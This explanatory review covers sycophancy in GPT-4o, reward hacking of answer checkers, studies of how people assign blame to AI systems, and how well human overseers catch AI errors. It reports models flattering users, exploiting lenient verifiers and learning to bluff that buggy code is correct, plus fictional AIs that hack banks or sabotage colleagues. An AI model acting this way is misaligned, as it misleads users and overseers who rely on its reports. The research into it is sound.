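OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

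OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

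OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the results look good.

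The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval through such ratings will also do well when tested on them. The expert testers had the advantage of spending a long time with the model and not having to reduce their opinions to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

People who use these buttons are also rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested the idea, but it would help explain why outside raters in other experiments showed little preference for flattery.

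This is the best-documented case of the problem in a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no figures for how much the user ratings contributed.

### Replacing ratings with checks

For some tasks, developers can avoid ratings. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests, and the result is the reward. A confident tone therefore doesn't help a wrong answer pass the check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes this method as a main way of improving models' reasoning.

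But the checks can also be wrong. Four versions of widely used maths checkers accepted 54% to 95% of answers that were equivalent to the official solution but written differently. Tests of code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, an automated search found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests.

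If a checker's errors are random, their average effect is easy to calculate. The useful part of the training signal shrinks to

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. In one study of maths problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job had 33.6% and 16.2%, which makes J about 0.50. The signal would be half as strong but would still point the right way. In another study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for clean rewards. Some models are much less tolerant, and one collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

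Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one experiment, researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

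*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this with tasks where the true reward for every answer is known exactly. In every replication run, training with an over-lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training with an exact one, though the difference wasn't always significant. But leniency isn't always harmful. One study in the survey found that leaky code tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but hardly affected the model's real accuracy.

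The same distinction probably applies to human raters. Their unrelated mistakes partly cancel out and mainly slow training. But if most of them share a shortcut, such as trusting a confident tone, the model can learn to exploit it, even if the shortcut misleads them only occasionally.

Checking only the final answer also misses how the model got there. A model that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets full credit, much like the delivery robot that crossed on red and met no traffic. Many questions have no answer key, so developers extending the method to medicine and open-ended writing rely on written criteria and language-model judges, and some of these judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

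Even in programming, some correct statements are impossible to check. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that have to cover both cases. Their models looked at a program and could either call it correct, which always earned a reward of *b*, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed, which earned *r* if the program did fail on that input. Falsely calling a buggy program correct therefore still earns *b*. If the model finds a failing input with probability *p*, the honest answer earns *pr* on average, so honesty earns more only when *pr* is greater than *b*.

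One model found working examples 73.5% of the time. If a bluff and a working example both receive a reward of 1, the model averages 1 by bluffing and 0.735 by being honest. The reward for a working example would have to be at least 1.36 times as large for honesty to match bluffing. Across programming, logic puzzles and school maths, no training run with a reward above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Most runs well below it did, but some just below it recovered because the model got better at finding proof during training.

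When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for a bluff, two programming models made the opposite mistake and called about half of the correct programs buggy. These were small models and the researchers set the rewards deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial systems learn to bluff. But the models learned to give false assurances when they were rewarded for claims that nobody had checked, even though no human rater was involved.

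## How people blame and credit AI systems, users and developers

Suppose an engineer relies on a model's false claim that a program has no bugs, the company ships the program, and thieves later exploit a bug. People might blame the model, the engineer, or the developer whose training rewarded the model for unsupported claims. Researchers mostly study such judgements by describing a fictional incident and asking people to rate those involved.

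### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reached the well-known conclusion that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". In dozens of experiments, 5,904 people in the United States read about an action and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional it was. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that a human had acted and the others that a machine had. They put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where a wrongness of 0.5 means neither right nor wrong.

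In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker can either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails. In this scenario and several involving accidents, participants on average considered the action right when a human took it and wrong when a machine did.

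Hidalgo and colleagues then used more than 27,000 individual responses to estimate how wrongness (W) depends on harm (H) and intention (I). Leaving out a constant and random error, their model is:

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I)

| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (b₁) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Intention (b₂) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (b₃) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

Because of the last term, the effect of intention depends on how harmful the action is. For an action with a harm of 0.8, raising intention from 0.1 (close to an accident) to 0.9 (almost fully deliberate) increases wrongness by about 0.06 for a machine and about 0.20 for a human. The calculations are 0.8 × (−0.168 + 0.303 × 0.8) for the machine and 0.8 × (−0.163 + 0.513 × 0.8) for the human.

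The negative numbers for intention mean that a harmless action looks better if it is deliberate. Intention starts to count against a human when harm exceeds 0.32, and against a machine when harm exceeds 0.55.

The model also shows that the slogan overstates the difference between how people judge humans and machines. When harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the wrongness of a nearly accidental action (intention 0.1) rises by 0.23 for a machine and 0.14 for a human. The wrongness of an almost fully deliberate action (intention 0.9) rises by 0.37 for a machine and 0.39 for a human. People therefore care about the results of deliberate actions about as much for humans as for machines. The main difference is that they are more willing to forgive a human for unintended harm.

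Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, so people seem to judge humans by outcomes too. Intention alone explains at most 2%, but this understates its role because participants rated some deliberate actions very right and others very wrong, and these ratings largely cancel out when intention is the only variable in the model. Including harm, intention and their product raises the explained variation to 43% for machines and 48% for humans.

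Hidalgo and colleagues call the slogan a simplification and describe one of their assumptions as "heroic". Their model treats harm and intention as facts about a scenario, but both are participants' own ratings, which changed depending on who had acted. For example, when a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian, people rated the action as more intentional if a machine was driving. The model also mostly compares different scenarios rather than lucky and unlucky versions of the same decision, so it can't show whether outcome bias is stronger for machines.

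People sometimes judge humans more harshly than machines. Participants did so when a hiring or university admissions decision was biased, and they also gave humans more credit than machines for correcting the bias.

### Machines that seem able to plan

People may focus on a machine's results because they doubt that it can intend anything. If so, they should judge a machine more like a person when it seems better able to plan and act. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 625 people in the UK. Participants read nine stories about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines, each described as having high or low *agency* (the ability to plan and act) and high or low *experience* (the ability to feel).

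Giving a machine more agency made people judge its harmful accidents more like those of humans. With intention at 0.1, increasing harm from 0 to 1 raised judged wrongness by 0.38 for a low-agency machine, 0.25 for a high-agency machine and 0.23 for a human. Describing a machine as able to feel had no consistent effect.

The researchers also report that agency made intention matter more, but this finding is less certain. In their simplified equations, which keep only the terms that were significant in both of their analyses, raising intention from 0.1 to 0.9 at a harm of 0.8 adds 0.38 to wrongness for a high-agency machine and 0.18 for a low-agency one. If all terms are kept in the fuller analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, the increases for a machine that cannot feel are 0.31 and 0.30, so agency makes almost no difference.

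In this study, people clearly held intention against machines, whatever the machines' agency. The same increase in intention added 0.27 to wrongness for all the machines together and 0.44 for a human. Both figures are much larger than in the American data, so the second half of the slogan looks weaker.

### Credit and blame for a driving assistant

In those stories a human or a machine acts alone, but in practice many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied this case in *Intelligence brings responsibility*. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with priority. The versions differ in whether the driver's AI assistant gives spoken advice or makes the steering wheel vibrate, whether it is active, and whether there is a crash.

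Each of 746 participants read one version and said how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The form of the advice made no difference, but the other changes did:

| Change in the story | AI assistant's responsibility | Driver's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant active instead of inactive, crash | +47 | −28 |
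| Assistant active instead of inactive, no crash | +137 | −43 |
| No crash instead of a crash, assistant active | +86 | No significant change |

When the driver avoided a crash, participants considered the active assistant about as responsible as the driver, even though most of them described it as a tool. When the car crashed, they rated the assistant 68 points less responsible than the driver.

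Longin and colleagues then replaced the AI with a warning system that didn't use AI. Whether this system was active had no significant effect on how much responsibility people assigned to it or to the driver. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with a device only if it has some intelligence. But this follow-up, with 194 people, included only crashes. An ordinary alarm might also get a lot of credit for preventing a crash, so the experiment doesn't show that the 86-point gap is specific to AI.

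If the pattern holds outside fictional stories, an assistant's reputation could improve faster than its record justifies, because it would get credit for the accidents it helps prevent while drivers would take most of the blame for those that happen.

### When the AI chooses how to do the job

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI system decides for itself. In their story, the system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. Participants from the UK and the US rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee what would happen. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

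| Version | Party | Cause | Blame | Foresight | Likelihood of the loss without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | User | 82 | 87 | 81 | 24 |
| | AI | 62 | 47 | 52 | 22 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | User | 51 | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| | AI | 80 | 74 | 69 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | User | 48 | 49 | 41 | 48 |
| | AI | 78 | 73 | 69 | 29 |

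Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method. Letting it also choose the goal made no further difference, even though the goal it chose was to get money in order to gain influence over society. In that version, participants still gave the user a blame rating of 49.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the human and AI roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose hacking, participants gave the human a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice in the original story. The AI that asked for the money got about 25, half as much as the human user who made the same request. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants also blamed a human more than an AI in either role.

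Real incidents also involve the company that built the system, so Carro and Lagnado added a developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. A malicious user then ordered the hacking. Participants thought the developer and the user caused the loss to a similar degree. They blamed the user more but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the loss.

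In another version, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money. Participants saw the developer as about as much a cause as the AI that carried out the attack. They judged the developer's contribution to the loss similarly whether it had ignored test results or never run the tests. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly affected the ratings of the AI.

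The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user did exactly the same thing as before, asking only for money. Participants gave the language model a blame rating of 70 and the tool 79, while the user's rating fell from 50 to 28. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so rating two parts of the AI didn't force them to blame the user less.

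How an investigator describes a system may therefore affect how people judge its user. However, the evidence comes from one fictional story and from comparing groups that the researchers recruited for separate studies. The groups also differed in age, averaging about 38 in the study with a single AI and 45 in the study that split the AI up.

### Handing a decision to a machine

Managers might use AI to escape blame if people are more forgiving when a machine fails. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with real money at a German university.

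Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's bonus. The agent was another participant for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other person received the bonus if that answer was correct.

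That person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They had to say in advance what they would do for each possible choice and result. The average changes in pay were:

| Agent available | Own work, success | Delegated, success | Own work, failure | Delegated, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +20.28 | +20.94 | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Machine | +23.78 | +27.00 | +8.53 | +12.96 |

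When the result was bad, people who had delegated to a machine got 4.43 units more than people who had done the work themselves, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a human made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, although "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't report a direct comparison of the two groups. People who delegated to a machine and failed got 4.43 units more than those who failed by themselves, while those who delegated to a human and failed got 0.97 more. Based on the researchers' figures, a gap this large between machine and human would arise by chance about one time in five even if the kind of agent made no difference. People who delegated to a machine and succeeded also got 3.22 units more than those who succeeded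 by themselves, a difference that wasn't significant but was nearly as large as the one after a failure. Participants may have liked the decision to use the machine, whatever the result.

People showed little sign of trying to exploit this leniency. They delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to a human 46% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant. Those who expected to have made more mistakes on the puzzles were more likely to delegate.

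Other experiments had the opposite result. In a scenario about lewd advertising, Hidalgo and colleagues found that using a machine moved responsibility up the chain of command. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect among teammates. They asked 302 people to imagine assessing bank loans with either a human or an AI partner, then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. Nothing in the story indicated who was at fault.

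Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a 100-point scale. They assigned themselves an average of 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human. In three further experiments, the human's share was 9 to 14 points higher with an AI partner, whether participants were judging themselves or someone else. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this accounted statistically for at least part of the effect. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, but they found the same pattern in all four.

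These findings may be compatible with Feier and colleagues' result, because the situations differed. Feier and colleagues' participants handed over the whole task, and everyone knew whose answer had failed. The loan officers worked alongside the AI, and nobody knew which of them had made the mistake. People may think that someone who works with an AI had a chance to correct it, and that someone who hands over the whole task had less control.

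### Blaming the wrong AI, or all of them

A system can also contain several AI agents, and people may have to work out which one caused a failure. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft and two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and the other how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

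Each aircraft could fly only once, for at most two minutes, so sending out too many early could lose the game later. Researchers who train AI systems face a similar difficulty, the *credit assignment problem*, when a reward arrives only after a long series of actions.

Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decision that had gone wrong and tended to blame one of the two advisers. Their next changes had little to do with what had caused the bad result.

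The researchers used badly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games. Results were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the advice, since a player could win with bad advice or lose with good advice. The analysis covered only 26 people, all of whom played video games, so the study is better evidence that such mistakes happen than of how common they are. A company that made the same mistake could retrain or replace a component that had worked well and keep the one that caused the failure.

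People may also extend their judgement of one AI to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) investigated this in *The AI Double Standard* with a story about an assistant at work. The assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts its colleagues' work. In a neutral version, it downloads ordinary software. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

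When the story was about an unnamed assistant, the bad behaviour damaged the reputation of the whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. The rating rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The rating rose from 2.51 to 3.61 for AIs but hardly changed for humans (4.05 to 4.15).

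Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to each other than humans are. But even after reading about the bad AI, participants still thought that AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally. They may have changed their minds more about AIs because they had less experience with them, and so had more to learn from one dishonest assistant.

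How far this generalisation is justified depends on what the systems have in common. Two copies of the same model are likely to share a flaw, so a failure by one is good evidence about the other but much weaker evidence about a different company's model.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement about whether people blame AI more or less than humans comes from making different comparisons. In Carro and Lagnado's story, participants blamed the AI that chose hacking more than the user who had asked for money, but less than a human who made the same choice.

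Whether people judge an AI more harshly than a human also depends on what they are asked. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 195 students about a trolley heading for five people. Either a railway worker or an AI program could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. Averaged over versions in which the trolley was and wasn't diverted, students rated the AI's blame at 44 out of 100 and the human's at 32. They also rated the AI's behaviour as less moral, but not as significantly more wrong or less permissible.

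Blame, cause, responsibility and punishment can also come apart:

- *Cause* can include a party that merely carried out someone else's plan. When the user ordered the hacking, Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI 62 for cause but only 47 for blame.
- *Responsibility* can mean credit as well as blame. Longin and colleagues' participants could call an assistant responsible for avoiding a crash, which wouldn't make sense if the question were about blame.
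- *Punishment* needs someone to punish. Feier and colleagues' participants could change the delegator's pay, but there was no way to fine the algorithm.

Results can also conflict because studies measure responsibility differently. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study had to divide responsibility between a human and an AI team member, so assigning less to the AI meant assigning more to the human. When participants rate each party separately, they can blame all of them or none.

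When a story includes other people, participants can blame them instead of the AI. The trolley story includes no developer or user. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people judged a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. Stuart and Kneer suggest that harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors could assign fault to victims and users as well as the AI, and only about a quarter of the responses analysed assigned any to the AI.

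Findings about autonomy are also inconsistent. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes one study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. In another, by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed a robot about as much as its surroundings when it wasn't autonomous, and almost as much as its human partner when it was.

Researchers may mean different things by autonomy. Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI was free to decide, while Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo varied the mental abilities in its description. An AI can have one without the other, since a highly capable model may have strict instructions and a simple program may run without supervision. Nyilasy and colleagues found that the AI's perceived lack of autonomy helped to explain their results, but beliefs about its mind did not.

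### What would have happened otherwise

Experiments can show whom people blame, but judging whether they are right requires a separate standard. Longin and colleagues cite one possibility, a formal account that the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004. It is based on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

If changing one party's action would have prevented the outcome, that party's degree of responsibility is 1. Sometimes other things would have to change before the party's action could make a difference. If the smallest number of such changes is *k*, the degree of responsibility is:

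1 / (*k* + 1)

Suppose three users separately order an AI to hack the same bank, and any one order is enough to cause the attack. If one user withdraws their order, the attack still happens. That user's choice would matter only if the other two withdrew theirs, so *k* is 2 and each user's responsibility is one third. If only one user had given the order, that user's responsibility would be 1. A party whose action could not have contributed to the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

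Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. If an attack needs both a user's order and an AI that will carry it out, the user and the AI are each fully responsible for it.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, which depends on the outcome. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting, given what it believed. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that asking an AI for money will lead it to rob a bank. If the AI does rob one, the user's responsibility is 1 but the blame is only 0.01. A user who orders the robbery and thinks it is 90% likely to succeed has a blame of 0.9, even if it fails.

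This account can explain the credit people gave the driving assistant. Suppose the assistant gives the same warning in both versions and the driver would have crashed without it. If the driver heeds the warning, the driver and the assistant each have a responsibility of 1 for avoiding the crash. If the driver ignores it, the car would have crashed with or without the warning, so the driver's responsibility is 1 and the assistant's is 0. The assistant should therefore get much more credit than blame, while the driver's rating should stay the same, which is roughly what Longin and colleagues found. People may be judging reasonably who made a difference, rather than showing outcome bias. The formula doesn't explain why, after a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher when it was active than when it was inactive.

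In the hacking story, people's ratings of foresight are a much better guide to their blame ratings than their judgments of who made a difference. In all six rows of the study's table, blame is within eight points of foresight, as one might expect if people judge blame in something like Chockler and Halpern's sense. When the user ordered the attack, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24) or without the AI (22), yet they gave the user a blame rating of 87 and the AI 47.

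The match could arise because people base blame on what they think each party could foresee, or because they first decide whom to blame and then assume that this party must have foreseen the loss. Raters of chatbot answers similarly let their impression of one quality affect their judgment of another.

Under this account, it is harder to justify blaming the user less when the AI is described as two parts. The attack still depended on the user's request, so the user's responsibility should have stayed the same. If anything, participants thought the request mattered more, since they rated the likelihood of the loss without the user at 31, compared with 41 when the AI was described as a single system. But their rating of the user's foresight fell from 42 to 18, along with the blame. It is hard to see why a user would be less able to predict a system's behaviour because someone else later described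 its parts separately.

The formula also treats humans and machines alike. Participants gave a human 20 more points of blame than an AI for choosing to hack the banks. This may be partly because they thought the human could better foresee the loss, as they rated the human's foresight at 81 and the AI's at 69. A difference in foresight doesn't explain why people are more lenient towards those who delegate to a machine. Feier and colleagues matched the algorithm's error rate to people's and showed participants how often each agent failed. Someone choosing to delegate could therefore expect about the same risk of costing the other person a bonus with either agent, and would deserve about the same blame.

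## How well people supervising a running system catch its errors

Organisations appoint overseers to spot an AI system's mistakes in time to prevent harm. Whether an overseer can do this depends on what the job lets them see and do. After harm happens, though, it is easy to assume that they should have seen it coming.

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework for this work at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They describe oversight as a repeating cycle of four steps. Suppose software looks for bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist checks its results:

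- *Notice.* The radiologist has to pick up signs that a result may be wrong. They may miss these signs because the software shows them late or not at all, or because attention fades during long stretches when nothing happens.
- *Understand.* They have to work out how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. They may misread the signs, for example by taking a high probability score as proof of a bleed.
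- *Decide.* They have to choose whether to overrule the software. A hospital that rewards speed gives them a reason to let a doubtful result through.
- *Intervene.* They have to correct the report or get someone to suspend the tool. This fails if they lack the permission, skill or time.

An overseer who gets each step right 90% of the time will deal with only about two-thirds of errors, if the steps succeed or fail independently. Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

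The framework also sets out three levels of success. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person also finds errors while the system appears to be working. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the person must also leave correct outputs unchanged.

### Seeing an error and being ready to object

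Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to analyse how well people catch a system's errors. The theory separates an overseer's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their *criterion*, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, points out that a single accuracy score can't separate the two. The score may change because the overseer has become better at spotting errors or because they have become more suspicious.

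Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the overseer catches 70% of the errors but also flags 10% of the good outputs. The overseer catches 35 errors and raises 95 false alarms, so only 27% of the flags are right.

Now suppose the developer improves the system until only 0.5% of outputs are wrong. In 1,000 outputs, the same overseer catches three or four of the five errors and still raises about 100 false alarms, so about 3% of flags are right. The overseer is as good at the job as before, but colleagues who check the flags will nearly always find nothing wrong and may stop taking them seriously.

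The overseer could respond by objecting less often, but would then miss more errors. The table shows what happens at the 5% error rate when the criterion changes but sensitivity doesn't. It uses the standard assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for good outputs and one for wrong ones.

| Readiness to object | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Flags that are right |
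|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| As in the example | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| High | 45 | 285 | 14% |

The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the original example, the overseer raises 2.7 false alarms for every error caught, so oversight is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the improved system, a missed error has to be about 28 times as harmful. That is probably true of a missed brain bleed, but not of a missed clumsy sentence in an email.

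*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same theory to find the criterion that gives the best overall outcome. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the overseer in the example would do best by catching only 23% of errors at the 5% error rate, and 2% at the 0.5% rate. An overseer who rarely objects to a reliable system may therefore be acting sensibly. Rarely objecting becomes a serious problem when errors are rare but very harmful, and organisations often want an overseer because of such errors.

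### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The example assumes that the overseer judges each output independently, but that may be hard once the overseer has seen the system's answer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe *automation bias*, in which people rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This reduces sensitivity, because the overseer then makes the same mistakes as the system.

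*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, much as Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested different ways of supporting people who judge the output of a mostly reliable AI and concluded that it is hard to help them meaningfully.

People also ignore good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a lab study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This doesn't mean they ignored the advice in all the other cases, since advice that agrees with a prediction gives no reason to change it.

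In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made predictions about them. Those who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so having a person make the final prediction reduced accuracy.

The review also describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. In another, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier decisions.

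Good oversight requires people to object more often when the system is wrong. These rates don't show whether they do, because a judge who overrules 30% of an algorithm's recommendations might be correcting all of its errors or rejecting only its good advice.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues looked for such a difference among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

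The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had already measured. They had added up numbers for five minutes, and had also received a sum of money, which tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers assigned them to three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
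- 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

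Participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion and report finding no automation bias.

But these professionals overruled the AI too often, which cost them money, and its recommendations still shifted their choices towards men. In signal detection terms, they objected readily, but their objections were not concentrated on the unfair recommendations.

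One reason may be that the experiment paid participants for picking good performers. In tests, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% versus 85% for hiring), so participants had a financial reason to accept the generic AI's discrimination. A similar conflict exists in real jobs. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

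In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them. This link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the AI neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of people's own biases. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overruled the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports.

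Review can make a system's results fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' work on a measure of gender balance, where higher means fairer. An AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone, but 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. The highest scores came when recruiters looked through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates by hand. These recruiters could add people the AI had missed, while Gaudeul and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two candidates, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

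It can also be unclear what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may measure fairness with a statistic, while European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. If the two standards disagree about a job applicant, a person overseeing the system who objects to its decision is right under only one of them.

### How developers review the work of software agents

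Software agents pose a different problem because they can write more code than their overseers have time to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they handle this. Nearly all used agents at least several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

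The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Stepping in often didn't help. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

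The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. They found this hard because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, it might also change something else, so they had to review everything again. They had adopted four shortcuts to save time:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One developer read the plan and the result but said of the work between them, "I don't care what it does in between."
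- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

These shortcuts can let errors through, as raters' shortcuts can. Tests are the strongest of the four, but wrong fixes can still pass them, as in SWE-bench Verified. A good plan helps only if the agent followed it. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest, because developers check its work least on the subjects where they are least able to recognise an error.

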